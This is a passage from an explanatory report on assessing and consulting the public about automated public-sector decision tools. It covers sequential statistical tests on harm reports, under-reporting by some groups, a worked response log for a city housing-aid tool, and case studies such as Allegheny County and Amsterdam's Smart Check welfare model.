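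The bound also depends on how often the city checks the reports. An official who waits for 200 reports and checks once can use an ordinary statistical test, but waiting leaves more applicants at risk. Each additional check is another opportunity to mistake coincidence for a pattern, so a city that checks as each report comes in needs a sequential test, like the one used to monitor posts about ChatGPT.

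The city must also divide its allowance for false alarms among the groups it tests, as a team watching several ChatGPT topics would. If it accepts a 10% chance of a false alarm overall and tests ten groups, a Bonferroni correction allows 1% for each group. Allowing 10% for each of ten unrelated groups would create a 65% chance of at least one false alarm.

Dai, Gradu and colleagues offer two kinds of sequential test. The simpler one counts the group's reports. After *t* reports in total, the assessor flags the group if its count reaches

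*t* × *β* × *s*₀ + *C* × √(2.07 × *t* × ln(*k* × (2 + log₂ *t*)² ÷ *α*))

Here *k* is the number of groups and *α* is the acceptable chance of any false alarm. The term before the plus sign is the expected count if the group were over-represented by a factor of exactly *β*. The rest is a margin for chance variation and repeated checking. The strict version sets *C* to ½, which guarantees that the chance of any false alarm is at most *α*. With one group and *α* = 10%, the city would need 47 of the 200 reports to come from the group to conclude that it was over-represented at all. An approximate version sets *C* to √(*βs*₀(1 − *βs*₀)). It needs fewer reports, but its guarantee holds only once many reports have arrived.

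The other kind of test works like a series of bets. A gambler starts with $1 and bets, before each report, that it will come from the group. To test for *β* = 1.5, the odds are set so that the bets are fair if the group's true share of reports is 15%. With a moderate stake, each report from the group multiplies the gambler's money by 1.425, and each other report multiplies it by 0.925. If the share is 15%, the average multiplier is (0.15 × 1.425) + (0.85 × 0.925) = 1, so the gambler can expect no profit. When the bets are fair, the chance of ever reaching $10 is at most one in ten.

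After 42 reports from the group and 158 from others, the gambler has about $13. A city testing only this group, with *α* = 10%, could conclude that the group is over-represented by a factor of more than 1.5. A city testing ten groups would have to wait until the gambler had $100, which would take about 360 reports if the group's share stayed at 21%. Testing 100 groups would raise the number of reports only to about 540, because the money grows by multiplication. The researchers' version also adjusts the stake after every report.

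The table gives the lower bounds on over-representation for 42 of 200 reports, with a 10% chance of a false alarm.

| How the city checks | Testing one group | Testing ten groups |
|---|---|---|
| Once, after 200 reports | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| After every report, by betting with a fixed stake | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| After every report, with the approximate count | 1.2 | 1.1 |

Dividing these by 1.5 gives a minimum relative risk of between about 0.75 and 1.15. None of the results supports the claim that these applicants face at least 40% more risk, and in most of them the city could not rule out that their risk is average. Two hundred reports justify a closer look at the payslips, but they do not prove a disparity if the group might also be reporting more readily.

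### Results on vaccines and mortgages

The researchers tried their tests on a harm that doctors already knew about. COVID-19 vaccines raised the risk of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, mainly in young men. The researchers put the VAERS reports that mentioned myocarditis in date order and tested 29 groups defined by age and sex. They set *β* at 2 and allowed a 10% chance of a false alarm.

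| Test | Men aged 18 to 29 flagged after | Boys aged 12 to 17 flagged after |
|---|---|---|
| Approximate count | 34 reports (22 February 2021) | 256 reports (10 May) |
| Betting | 61 reports (23 March) | 241 reports (8 May) |
| Strict count | 69 reports (28 March) | 530 reports (30 May) |

Younger teenagers could not get the vaccine until May, which helps explain the later dates for boys. The researchers chose a threshold of 2 because they assumed that no group files mistaken reports at more than twice the average rate of all reports. If that is true, mistaken reports alone cannot explain an over-representation greater than 2.

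Early detection would have been valuable because studies confirming that young men were at the highest risk came later. But the researchers knew which side effect to look for. They suggest that case studies from early 2021 could have prompted someone to run the test. This is plausible, but the earliest date in the table leaves little time for it. They also had to estimate how many people in each group had been vaccinated by multiplying the share in each age band by the share of each sex.

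Mortgages were harder to test because lenders publish data on loan decisions but no reports from applicants, so the researchers simulated reports using 2019 data on 183,000 applicants to three large US lenders. They defined harm as a lender refusing a loan to someone whose debts were low relative to their income. They tested 115 groups defined by race, sex and age, under three assumptions about which refused applicants would report. The table shows how many reports the betting test needed to flag a group, averaged over 100 random orderings, with the group's true relative risk in brackets.

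| Who reports | *β* = 1.2 | *β* = 1.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly people with healthy finances | 638 (1.70) | 16,425 (1.98) |
| Everyone whom a lender refused | 519 (1.65) | 9,977 (1.89) |
| Mostly people with poor finances | 403 (1.65) | 4,629 (1.76) |

The groups it flagged really were worse off, even when most reports came from people the lender may have had good reason to refuse. This is reassuring because some groups' reporting broke the calculation's assumption. A *β* of 1.8 allows for a group filing 1.5 times as many reports per harm as average, but when everyone reported, the most extreme group filed 2.3 times as many. The approximate count was less reliable. In one setting it stopped after an average of 271 reports, and the groups it flagged had an average relative risk of only 1.05.

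Being more cautious about reporting habits, by raising *β* from 1.2 to 1.8, multiplied the number of reports needed by between 11 and 26. A housing office that receives 200 reports a year would need more than 20 years to collect even the smallest number in the right-hand column. Its own case is easier because it has fewer, larger groups to test, and both kinds of test find a large group sooner than a small one with the same over-representation. Still, it makes sense to start with a low *β* and raise it if the test flags a group quickly. The researchers show that reusing the same reports in this way is statistically valid.

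### Groups that stay quiet

The test fails most seriously when a group suffers more harm but reports a smaller share of it. For example, a group with twice the average risk of harm and half the average number of reports per harm would file its expected share of reports, so no version of the test would flag it.

Evidence from consumer fraud suggests that gaps of this size are realistic. In *Whose Voice Do We Hear in the Marketplace?*, Raval (2018), an economist at the US Federal Trade Commission, compared lists of victims from nine legal cases against companies with the complaints about the same companies. Raval estimated that complaints per victim fall by 61% as the share of Black residents in a postal area goes from zero to 100%, and by 43% for the same change in the share of Hispanic residents. With a 61% gap, one community would need more than two and a half times as many victims as another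 to produce the same number of complaints.

Publicising the channel may not be enough to close the gap. It also appeared among people who had lost thousands of dollars, who would surely have known about the loss and had good reason to find out where to complain. Raval thinks lower trust in society generally explains the gap better than lack of awareness, though the evidence is limited. The data describe neighbourhoods rather than individuals, and fraud rather than automated decisions, so the city should not copy the percentages.

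The size of the harm affected reporting even more. There were between 0.35 and 7.3 complaints per 1,000 victims where victims lost roughly $30 to $110, and between 28 and 144 where they lost about $500 or more. A housing office should therefore expect to hear about refusals far more often than about short delays, and test the two separately.

Raval proposes giving more weight to complaints from communities that under-report. Complaints from majority-Black areas would count about twice as much as those from a typical area. Heavily Black areas had only slightly more complaints per person than areas with few Black residents, but after weighting, their estimated rate of victimisation was more than three times as high.

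Setting the weights requires an independent measure of harm, which the housing office can get by having experienced caseworkers decide a random sample of refused applications again, without seeing the tool's recommendation. The city could then check how many of the wrongly refused applicants in each group had reported the error, which would replace the guess about *b* with an estimate. The sample would also measure each group's error rate directly. Reports would still be useful between samples, and for finding errors that the reviewing caseworkers make too.

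The reporting channel also affects who appears in the data. In Raval's *Which Communities Complain to Policymakers?*, which covers millions of complaints, people in Black and college-educated areas complained to the CFPB at much higher rates than to the Federal Trade Commission or the Better Business Bureaus. A city that collects reports by web form, by phone and through advice centres should record the channel used for each report.

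### Campaigns, missing counts and people who never find out

A reporting system can also receive a flood of organised reports. The CFPB received just over 150,000 complaints about credit reporting in 2019 and more than five million in 2025. It blames the increase on credit-repair firms, social media influencers and AI tools that file complaints on people's behalf, and says it can no longer rely on the data to show what consumers experience. It now verifies users' email addresses and phone numbers, and tells third parties to disclose their involvement.

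Such checks can also discourage people with genuine complaints. In February 2026 the bureau added three pages of notices that users must click through before they can complain, according to Bloomberg Government's *CFPB Makes Industry-Friendly Changes to Complaint Database* (2026). The National Consumer Law Center objected in *Despite new hurdles, consumers should continue to submit complaints* (2026) that the notices make people agree to onerous and legally doubtful statements. Consumer Finance Monitor reports that the center also disputes that abuse is the main reason for the increase, and blames persistent errors in credit files.

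The bureau's figures give that view some support. The three big credit-reporting companies closed 2.1 million complaints in 2025 with relief other than money, up from 1.3 million a year earlier. Many of those complaints may have had merit, although the bureau found that companies used that category of relief inconsistently.

The housing office can avoid much of this dispute because every applicant already has a case number. Staff can use it to confirm that a report concerns a real decision and to count each decision once. They should also ask whether anyone helped with the report, then run the test with and without the assisted reports. Suppose 22 of the 42 reports came through one advice centre. Without them, the group would have 20 of 178 reports and be over-represented by a factor of only 1.1. The city should not discard those 22, since the centre may be helping people who would not otherwise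 have reported. It should read the case files to find out how many of the refusals were wrong.

Errors in the count of people exposed can distort the results as much as errors in the reports. If applicants who need an interpreter were 15% of those the tool screened, their over-representation would fall from 2.1 to 1.4, and the minimum relative risk from 1.4 to 0.93. This error could easily occur if the city launched the tool first in a neighbourhood with many recent immigrants but used citywide figures. Counting the applications the tool actually screened, by group and by month, would avoid it. For a commercial chatbot, the company may be the only one with such figures, and Gailmard and colleagues consider access to them essential for judging how serious a set of reports is.

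Even with correct counts, comparing groups will not reveal a fault that harms them all equally. The city should also track total reports per 1,000 applications and compare that rate with earlier months' rates, much as VAERS staff compare how often side effects are reported with the usual frequency.

Some people never report a mistake because they do not know that software was involved in the decision. Others know this but cannot tell that the decision was wrong. Statistical correction cannot recover reports from a group whose members never file any. The city can at least use every refusal letter to tell the applicant, in the applicant's language, that a tool made a recommendation, what information it took from the payslip and how to report a mistake. An applicant who sees that the tool recorded her weekly wage as her daily wage can then report that specific error.

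A letter will not reach people who gave up before submitting the form. The city can look for them by comparing how many people start and finish the form in each language, and by asking advice workers who they have seen abandon it.

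## Turning feedback into a safety decision and publishing it

After six sessions and a pilot, the housing office will have pages of notes, some test results and a longer list of hazards than it started with. Two officials could read all of it and reach opposite conclusions. To prevent this, the city should write down how it will treat comments before anyone reads them.

### From comment to decision

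Each comment goes through five steps.

1. Rewrite it as a hazard or a question. A hazard states who could suffer harm, what would go wrong and under what conditions. The assessor keeps the person's own words beside the new version, so that anyone can see what the rewriting changed.
2. Check it against other evidence, such as old case files or test results, and mark it as confirmed, contradicted or untested.
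3. Rate how severe the harm would be and how many people it would reach, both overall and in the group it affects most.
4. Decide whether to fix the problem, limit the tool's use, reject the concern with reasons, or stop.
5. Enter all of this in the response log, with the post of whoever made the decision.

Severity needs a written scale. Three levels would do for the housing-aid tool.

| Level | What happens to the applicant | Example |
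|---|---|---|
| 1 | Extra effort | She has to send a payslip twice |
| 2 | A loss that the city can later make good | Aid arrives three weeks late, but the landlord agrees to wait |
| 3 | A loss that a later payment cannot undo | A family loses its home after a wrongful refusal |

Assessors rate the worst outcome that is reasonably likely if nobody catches the mistake. A wrongful refusal is therefore level 3, even though some applicants will appeal in time.

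The city also needs to set limits in advance, for example that the tool may wrongly refuse at most 1% of all applicants and at most 2% of any group. It can then make most decisions by comparing the findings with these limits.

| Finding | Decision |
|---|---|
| Level 3, and above a limit or untested | Stop, or limit the tool's use so that nobody faces the hazard |
| Level 3, but below the limits | Launch with extra checks, if the risk owner accepts the remaining risk in writing |
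| Level 1 or 2 | Fix it, or record why the repair is not worth the cost |
| The evidence contradicts the concern | Reject it, and state what new evidence would reopen it |
| An objection to having the tool at all | Refer it to whoever can cancel the project, for a written answer |

Under the first row, the city must prove that a serious hazard is absent or rare. Someone could abuse this by inventing alarming hazards, but step 1 offers some protection, because a fear remains a question unless someone explains what would go wrong. Testing a specific hazard often takes few resources. If the city has no other way to test the hazard, it can run a small pilot in which caseworkers decide every case without seeing the tool's recommendation.

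To find out whether two assessors really apply the scale alike, the city can have both rate the same 50 comments without conferring. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, a review of 210 standard safety tests for AI models, recommend reporting a measure of agreement such as Cohen's kappa, which allows for lucky matches:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

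If the assessors agree on 40 of the 50 comments, and would have agreed on 20 by chance, kappa is (0.8 − 0.4) ÷ (1 − 0.4), or about 0.67, where 1 is perfect agreement. The ten comments they disagreed on are more useful than the score because they show which definitions the city needs to rewrite.

### Three entries in the log

These invented entries show how the housing office might deal with three quite different comments.

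| | Entry 7 | Entry 12 | Entry 19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concern | "She earns 300 a week. The screen says 300 a day." | "My phone locked and I had to send everything again." | "I don't want a computer judging whether I'm poor enough." |
| Raised by | One interpreter | Eleven applicants | Two applicants and an advice centre |
| Hazard or question | The tool reads some foreign weekly wages as daily wages and recommends refusal | The form loses files when a phone locks | Should the city screen applications with software at all? |
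| Evidence | Confirmed. In 400 old applications from people who need an interpreter, the tool wrongly recommended 40 refusals | Confirmed on three of five phones | No test can settle it. Staff compared waiting times and errors with and without the tool |
| Severity and reach | Level 3. 10% of the group, 1% of all applicants | Level 1. Possibly thousands of applicants | Not rated. All applicants |
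| Decision | Stop. No launch | Fix before launch | Reject, but let anyone ask for a caseworker to decide without the tool |
| Reason | The rate is five times the group limit. Handling these cases by hand would add weeks to the group's wait | Saving drafts takes two days' work | The council expects shorter waits to prevent more evictions than the tool causes, once entry 7 is closed |
| Decided by | Director of housing | Project manager | City council, by seven votes to four |
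| What would change it | At most three errors in a new sample of 400 | A further report of lost files | Waits that have not fallen after a year |

Entry 7 blocks the launch even though only one person raised it and the overall error rate is within its limit. The retest has to allow for chance. Eight errors in 400 would be exactly 2%, but a tool still slightly over the limit could easily make seven or eight. If the true rate were 2%, a sample of 400 would contain three or fewer errors only about 4% of the time, so a result that good is fairly strong evidence that the repair worked.

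Entry 19 goes to the city council because the project team can change the tool but has no authority to decide whether the city should have one. The Federation of American Scientists, in *How State Leaders Can Put People First in AI Decision-Making* (2026), advises US states to ask whether to use AI at all before they ask how, and warns that too many leaders skip the first question. An assessor who filed entry 19 under "concerns about accuracy" would also miss the question of whether to use the tool.

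### Severity, popularity and averages

Eleven people mentioned the locked phone and one mentioned the misread wages, but these numbers mostly reflect who came to the sessions and what they could see. An applicant notices when her files disappear, but rarely when the software misreads her wages. Many similar comments are a good reason to investigate how many people a problem affects, but poor evidence of how badly it affects them.

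Yu and colleagues found that only 36 of the 210 tests they reviewed distinguish between levels of harm, and only 14 of those come with a principled reason for their levels. The other 22 rely on the judgement of their designers or a language model, or come with no reason.

Even a good severity scale can mislead assessors who multiply severity by the number of cases and compare the totals. In a test of how chatbots respond to teenagers in distress, Yu and colleagues weighted four levels of severity at 0, 0.1, 0.4 and 1, based on a clinical scale and expert judgement. If the housing office used the last three weights, 5,000 lost uploads would score 5,000 × 0.1 = 500, and 400 wrongful refusals would score 400 × 1 = 400. The phone problem would rank as more urgent, although no number of repeated uploads would make anyone lose their home. Setting a separate limit for each level avoids this. A widespread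 minor problem may have serious consequences for a few people, such as an applicant who misses a deadline because her files disappeared, and those consequences need their own entry.

Averages hide harm in a similar way. Suppose 100 applicants rate, from 0 to 10, how harmful it would be if they could correct the tool's mistakes only by phone. The 90 who speak the city's language rate it 2, and the 10 who need an interpreter rate it 9. The average is 2.7, and a majority would vote that the problem is minor. Both groups are right about their own situation, since a phone call is a nuisance for the first and may be impossible for the second.

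Real ratings also differ by group. Yu and colleagues cite an earlier study in which men found the same chatbot responses less toxic than women did. Conservative participants rated the responses as more emotionally aware than liberal participants did, and Black participants rated them as more emotionally aware than white participants did. Yu and colleagues conclude that a majority vote can erase minority views and mismeasure harm to the people most exposed to it. They do not say how large the differences were, so it is unclear how often keeping the groups' ratings separate would change a verdict.

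For the housing-aid tool, assessors should record each group's typical rating and base the severity level on the rating from the group that would bear the harm. They should also ask raters what would happen to people, because assessors cannot check a rating of 9 that has no explanation, and two or three people with strong feelings could otherwise block any system.

### Allegheny County: an objection with no place in the record

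Objections to having a system at all are the most likely to disappear from the record. Since August 2016, Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, has used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool to score families for the risk of child maltreatment when someone calls its hotline. *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (Pandey and Saxena, 2026) examined 22 documents about three US public systems, including eight about this tool, to see how officials recorded the public's views.

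The county described its process as a model of responsible governance. In a 2019 list of questions and answers that Pandey and Saxena quote, it called community engagement "a priority" and counted six meetings about the project, including three early ones to collect feedback from outside stakeholders. The process also included an outside ethics review and evaluations of the tool's introduction and effects.

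The evaluation of the tool's introduction lists the stakeholders as the department's staff and managers, service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and a family court judge. Families the tool might score do not appear as participants in any of the documents. At the meetings, people asked whether the tool would collect new data about families, and presenters replied that it used only data the county already had.

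Families' more basic objection was that the tool treats poverty as a sign of danger to a child. Pandey and Saxena found no official document showing that anyone had raised, considered or rejected this as a design issue. The ethics reviewers wrote that it was "hard to conceive of an ethical argument" against using the most accurate instrument, which assumes that the county should be predicting risk in this way. A 2024 evaluation measured accuracy and racial disparities, which are important, but a tool could do well on both and still count poverty against a family.

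This evidence is limited because someone may have raised the objection at a meeting without anyone writing it down, and the advocacy groups may have spoken for families. None of the eight Allegheny documents comes from a community group, so Pandey and Saxena took the families' view from research that Brown and colleagues published in 2019. Rhema Vaithianathan, a co-author of that study, was also lead author of the county's report on developing the model, so the objection had probably reached at least one of the tool's developers by 2019, even though it was not in the official record.

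A response log would have required the county to answer the families in writing, though not to agree with them. The county might reasonably have answered that ignoring information about a family's circumstances would leave some children in danger, and the families could then have disputed that answer.

### Amsterdam: a warning, a repair and a failed pilot

Amsterdam recorded a fundamental objection to Smart Check, a model that scored welfare applications and flagged those that might need a fraud investigation. The city started designing it in 2019, hoping to investigate fewer people and find more of the applications with errors. It consulted the Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 benefit recipients, advocates and other representatives.

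The council heard a detailed presentation in late 2021 and advised the city in March 2022 to stop. According to openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research site, the council objected that using a person's year of birth as a sign of possible fraud was discriminatory, that processing so much personal data to catch a small share of irregular applications was disproportionate, and that the city was running algorithms on citizens' data without transparency or democratic control. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), an investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw, reports that the council put the share of fraudulent applications at about 3%.

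The city removed age and some other variables, and took more care to show that it was using personal data responsibly. But it carried on with the project, and the Participation Council stopped taking part. In a response log, the entry on age would be marked as fixed, and the entry on whether the system should exist would be marked as not accepted. The elected city council could have decided whether the system should exist, but it learned of the project only in the month the pilot was due to start.

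The first test, in May 2022, partly supported the Participation Council's position. The model wrongly flagged applicants with a non-Western nationality at nearly twice the rate of those with a Western one. The developers corrected this by reweighting past cases in the training data. They also tested the caseworkers, which few organisations do, and found the opposite bias, with Dutch nationals and women wrongly flagged more often.

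From April to August 2023, the city ran the model on nearly 1,600 real applications while employees reviewed the same cases. The pilot was meant to test whether the model found more of the applications that needed investigation, wrongly flagged fewer people and treated groups more equally, but accounts of the results conflict.

| | The city's research site | The journalists' investigation |
|---|---|---|
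| Accuracy | Seemed better than the old method, with fewer false alarms | No better than caseworkers, and flagged more people than intended |
| Bias | Inconclusive | Now more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals |

The journalists had copies of the model and data on how it scored real applicants, so their account deserves considerable weight. The pilot was also small: if 3% of applications were fraudulent, it would have included only about 48 frauds, too few to reliably compare the model with caseworkers in each group. However, the model was also meant to flag honest mistakes.

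In both accounts, the city stopped because it could not be sure that the model did not discriminate, so the disagreement about accuracy matters less than it seems. In November 2023 Hans de Zwart, an outside adviser, recommended stopping, and the official in charge of social affairs, Rutger Groot Wassink, did so later that month. The city council agreed the following April. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 on consultants.

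The research site describes citizen participation as having a "crucial role". This is true for the variables, but its role in the final decision is doubtful, because that decision came 20 months after the Participation Council's advice and followed a failed test. Still, the council had identified the problem that ended the project. The city was arguably right to test the model instead of relying on either side's predictions, since the pilot was limited and stopped before the harm grew, but it could have answered the question of proportionality in 2022 at almost no cost. Ending the project did not remove discrimination, because the city went back to caseworkers whose decisions were biased according to its own analysis.

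The Participation Council no longer exists. The city government withdrew the ordinance behind it (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2024) on a proposal dated 12 December 2023, a few weeks after Smart Check ended. The withdrawal may have been unrelated to the project. Former members cannot join the council's successor under its published rules (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2025), so the new body lacks their experience of the case. A later amendment, Gemeente Amsterdam's *Wijzigingsbesluit verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet* (2025), reserves at least six of up to twelve seats for benefit clients or representatives of their organisations.

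### How officials discount comments

Officials sometimes ignore feedback because they doubt that the people who gave it speak for anyone else. *When Will Public Officials Listen?* (Migchelbrink and Van de Walle, 2019) tested this on 890 employees of the city of Antwerp. Each employee read four short descriptions of a colleague preparing a recommendation, for example on whether to build a playground. The descriptions randomly varied whether many or few residents had responded, and whether those residents were representative or "a select group of active local residents". The employees then rated, from 1 to 7, how strongly their own recommendation would depend on the residents' views.

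| Playground example | Few responses | Many responses |
|---|---|---|
| Select group | 3.5 | 4.2 |
| Representative group | 4.4 | 5.2 |

Using a statistical model, the researchers estimated that being representative added about one point and high turnout about 0.7. Officials who learned nothing about turnout or representativeness were more willing to use the residents' views than officials who learned that either was low.

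Weighing feedback by how representative its source is makes sense when the question is whether residents want a playground, but it is a mistake when someone reports a hazard. If an interpreter reports that the tool misread a wage, whether she is right does not depend on how typical she is. The experiment used uncontroversial subjects and imaginary cases, so it does not show that officials dismiss safety warnings in the same way. A simple precaution is to have one assessor check each hazard before learning who raised it or how many people did. Representativeness should count later, when the city uses people's preferences to decide how much risk to accept.

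### How interested parties slant them

Some stakeholders, such as vendors and landlords, have a financial interest in the decision. *Environmental Regulation Informed by Biased Stakeholders* (Ambec and Coria, 2024) works out how a regulator should treat advice from people with known interests. The regulator should allow a product if its benefits, *V*, are at least as large as the harm it does, *D*. A stakeholder counts the harm at *α* times its true size, and so recommends the product if *V* ≥ *αD*. The value of *α* is below 1 for firms and above 1 for environmental groups.

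Suppose the benefits are 7 and the harm is 10. The regulator should refuse, but a firm with an *α* of 0.5 counts only half the harm, so it compares 7 with 5 and recommends approval. It would recommend refusal only if the benefits were less than half the harm, and then refusal would certainly be right. Advice against the adviser's own interest is therefore the most informative. If the vendor of the housing-aid tool warned the city not to launch, the city should take that very seriously, but it would learn little from the vendor's approval.

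Ambec and Coria compared this with 4,939 comments on whether the EU should restrict certain hazardous chemicals.

| Who commented | Comments | Share supporting restriction | Average support, chemicals the EU restricted | Average support, chemicals it did not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firms and industry bodies | 3,610 | 3% | 11% | 4% |
| National authorities | 671 | 81% | 90% | 78% |
| Environmental groups and agencies | 658 | 90% | 94% | 92% |

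The last two columns weight each chemical equally, so they may not match the share of all comments. Only a quarter of the comments supported restriction, yet the EU restricted 120 of the 202 chemicals proposed, so regulators evidently did not just count comments. As the model predicts, support from firms differed noticeably between the two sets of chemicals, while support from environmental groups barely differed.

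This does not prove that the firms' comments changed anything. Firms were more likely to support restricting the more hazardous chemicals, which regulators had other reasons to restrict. Also, most of the supportive comments in the firms' category came from bodies such as the European Trade Union Confederation, which had little reason to share a manufacturer's bias. The model also assumes that everyone knows which way firms and environmental groups lean, but a rival vendor that lost the housing contract would have a reason to advise the city to stop, unlike the vendor that won it.

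The best direct evidence of slanting comes from applications to keep using such chemicals, where firms put the benefits at 100 times the costs and technical experts put them at 15 times. Ambec and Coria note that the firms may have been bad at estimating. In either case, the remedy is to ask for facts that someone else can check. The log should record any financial interest beside the comment, and the vendor should supply test results by group instead of a general assurance.

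### When governments publish no answer

The public may not be able to tell whether a government has read their comments, even when it has read every one carefully. In *Lost in Translation*, Aaronson and Moreno (2025) compared consultations on AI policy in three countries and concluded that none of the governments was truly responsive. Their evidence supports this conclusion better for two of the countries than for the third.

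After its consultation on open and closed AI models, the American government published a report that did not show how the comments had influenced it. Colombia gave people just over a week to comment on a national plan for AI and received 73 responses. It released the final version six days after the deadline, with the same structure and content as the draft. In it, the government credited citizens with improving the plan but identified no changes. When Aaronson and Moreno asked, the ministry replied that its staff had analysed the comments and used the relevant ones.

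The Australian government received 510 submissions and published a response about five months after the deadline. In it, the government linked concerns to actions, such as setting up a temporary expert group, and answered points from particular submissions, including one from an anonymous individual. Some may think the actions are too weak, but a member of the public could trace a concern from the submission to the government's answer, which is most of what a response log has to achieve.

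### What to publish and what to withhold

The housing office should publish its log with the verdict before the tool launches, so that outsiders can find mistakes while the city can still correct them. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (2024) describes an agency that released an algorithm for public comment. Outside researchers found logical errors and severe cuts for a large group of residents. In Idaho, an algorithm that set budgets for disabled people's care became public only through a lawsuit, and the court found the algorithm unconstitutional.

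| Publish | May withhold |
|---|---|
| Each concern, in the person's words where possible | Names, and details that would identify someone |
| The decision, the reason and the post of whoever decided | Names of junior staff |
| Severity scale, limits and test results by group | Figures for groups so small that readers could identify members |
| Who took part, by group and number, and who paid them | Contact details, and submissions that people made in confidence |
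| Known faults and what the city did about them | Instructions for exploiting a security flaw, until the city repairs it |
| Dissenting views and any vote | Nothing, unless a dissenter asks for anonymity |
| The result of any pilot, including a failure | Raw case files |

Translating or lightly editing quotations can protect people whose stories would identify them. Australia published 447 of its 510 submissions, and some of the others were confidential. When the city withholds an entry, it should still publish the entry's number, severity and decision, along with the reason for secrecy and a date for reviewing whether to keep the entry secret. Someone outside the project, such as the ombudsman, should see the full version, because officials could otherwise label every embarrassing entry a security risk.

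Commercial secrecy is a weaker reason not to publish. The city's contract can require the vendor to allow publication of test results, which reveal little about how the software works. Amsterdam disclosed Smart Check's 15 variables and several versions of the model, although agencies also argue that openness helps fraudsters. According to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*, the city immediately handed over everything the outlet's reporter had requested, while similar requests elsewhere had taken months or years.

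Amsterdam's entry in the national register shows why someone has to keep a publication up to date. Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, last changed in September 2025, marks Smart Check as out of use. It still lists the expected advantages, including more equal treatment and better accuracy than staff, in the present tense. It mentions neither the Participation Council's advice nor the pilot's results, so a resident who read only this page would learn that the model had ended but not why.

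### Signs that a consultation could not have changed anything

An organisation may listen properly and still reject what people tell it, so the outcome alone doesn't show whether a consultation was a sham. An outsider should look at which decisions were still open when the consultation began. Pandey and Saxena found the most constraint in Oakland, California, where the city council may approve police surveillance technology only after considering the advice of a Privacy Advisory Commission and finding that the benefits outweigh the costs. They credit four conditions: a legal power of refusal established beforehand, a reviewing body independent of the police, a requirement that the city justify the technology, and a yearly review. However, the commission only advises, and its nine volunteers had no full-time staff. A lawsuit alleged that the police and the city attorney had failed to give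 it documents it requested.

The other cases supply most of the warning signs, none of which is conclusive.

| Warning sign | Example | When it may be harmless |
|---|---|---|
| The organisation signed the contract first | Detroit police bought facial recognition in 2017 without public input or council approval | The buyer can still cancel cheaply |
| The final version appears within days, unchanged | Colombia's plan for AI | Few comments arrived, and the organisation answers each one |
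| The record counts meetings, not concerns | Allegheny County's six meetings | A separate log lists the concerns |
| Only intermediaries took part | Allegheny County's list of stakeholders | Affected people chose them as representatives |
| The organisation defines its own exceptions | A 2021 Detroit ordinance lets police bypass a council vote in emergencies that they define | An outside body reviews every exception |
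| Reviewers cannot get documents | Oakland's commission | The documents are irrelevant, and an independent person confirms it |

Before the first feedback session, a journalist or an advice centre can ask the housing office which decisions are still open, who will make them and when. If the office replies that the contract is signed and the launch is on 1 June, applicants can still help improve the form, but the city should not tell them they are helping decide whether to use the tool.

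## How consultation affects people who only hear about it

If 24 applicants take part in the housing office's sessions, everyone else in the city will learn about the sessions from a news report or a line in a letter, if at all. Organisations often hope that these people will think better of the project too. In the guidance that Kallina and colleagues examined, transparency is both a condition for involving stakeholders, who must know they can take part, and a result, because they learn how developers work. Data & Society, for example, argues that "people trust processes they understand and influence". But someone who only hears about a consultation has not influenced the process and may understand it no better than before.

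To study people who only hear about a consultation, researchers usually run survey experiments. They write several versions of a short text, called a vignette, that differ in one detail, such as whether the government consulted anyone. Each respondent reads one version, chosen at random. If the group reading each version is large enough, a clear difference between the groups' average answers is the effect of that detail.

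### A fairer process, but the same view of the decision

Beyers and Arras (2020), in *Stakeholder consultations and the legitimacy of regulatory decision-making*, tested this on 2,138 Belgian citizens and 228 leaders of companies that make, pack, sell or serve food. The subject was a packaging rule, not an automated system. Everyone read an invented newspaper article in which the European Environment Agency proposed to ban conventional plastic from food packaging. The ban would reduce pollution but would be expensive for companies and might raise prices. The article had five versions, which differed in whom they said the agency had consulted.

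Respondents then answered three questions about how the agency had reached its decision (procedure acceptance) and three about the ban itself (decision acceptance). They used seven-point scales, which the researchers converted to a range from 0 to 1. The table shows average procedure acceptance.

| Whom the agency consulted | Citizens | Company leaders |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| A committee of business groups | 0.35 | 0.35 |
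| A committee of consumer groups | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| A committee of both | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| Anyone who wished to comment | 0.44 | 0.39 |

The mixed committee raised citizens' scores by 0.16, or about one point on the original seven-point scale. That is a large effect for one detail in a newspaper article, but it only moved the average citizen from mild disapproval to neutrality. Citizens thought a committee of business groups was no better than no consultation. The results for company leaders are less precise because only 40 to 49 of them read each version. The leaders clearly preferred the mixed committee to no consultation or a consumer committee, but its advantage over the other two arrangements could be due to chance.

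Beyers and Arras had expected the open consultation to do best, since anyone could join in. It did not, possibly because the article named both sides on the mixed committee, whereas readers had to guess who would answer an open call. Another possible reason is that Belgians are used to negotiated politics. If the first explanation is right, the housing office would gain more by announcing that applicants' groups and landlords had sat on a panel together than by announcing that it had invited comments.

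The article given to the group without consultation may have exaggerated these gains. In a pilot, that version did not mention consultation, and many respondents complained that they could not judge the process. The final version stated that neither business nor consumer groups had been involved. Some of the 0.16 may therefore reflect a negative reaction to reading that these groups had been excluded. An organisation that says nothing about consultation might gain less by starting to consult.

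No form of consultation detectably changed decision acceptance, which averaged about 0.71 among citizens and 0.60 among company leaders. Beyers and Arras mention two earlier experiments on climate policy, one in China and one in India and the United States. In both, consulting business and civil society also improved people's view of the procedure, but neither experiment measured decision acceptance.

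Consultation may still have an indirect effect on people who dislike regulation. Beyers and Arras divided citizens into thirds by how acceptable they found the procedure, then predicted how acceptable citizens with different politics would find the ban.

| Opinion of the procedure | Decision acceptance, far left | Decision acceptance, far right |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest third | 0.72 | 0.36 |
| Highest third | 0.91 | 0.80 |

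Citizens on the far right mostly rejected the ban if they thought the procedure was poor, but accepted it if they thought the procedure was good. On the left, opinion of the procedure mattered less. Company leaders who liked the procedure also liked the ban more, whatever their politics.

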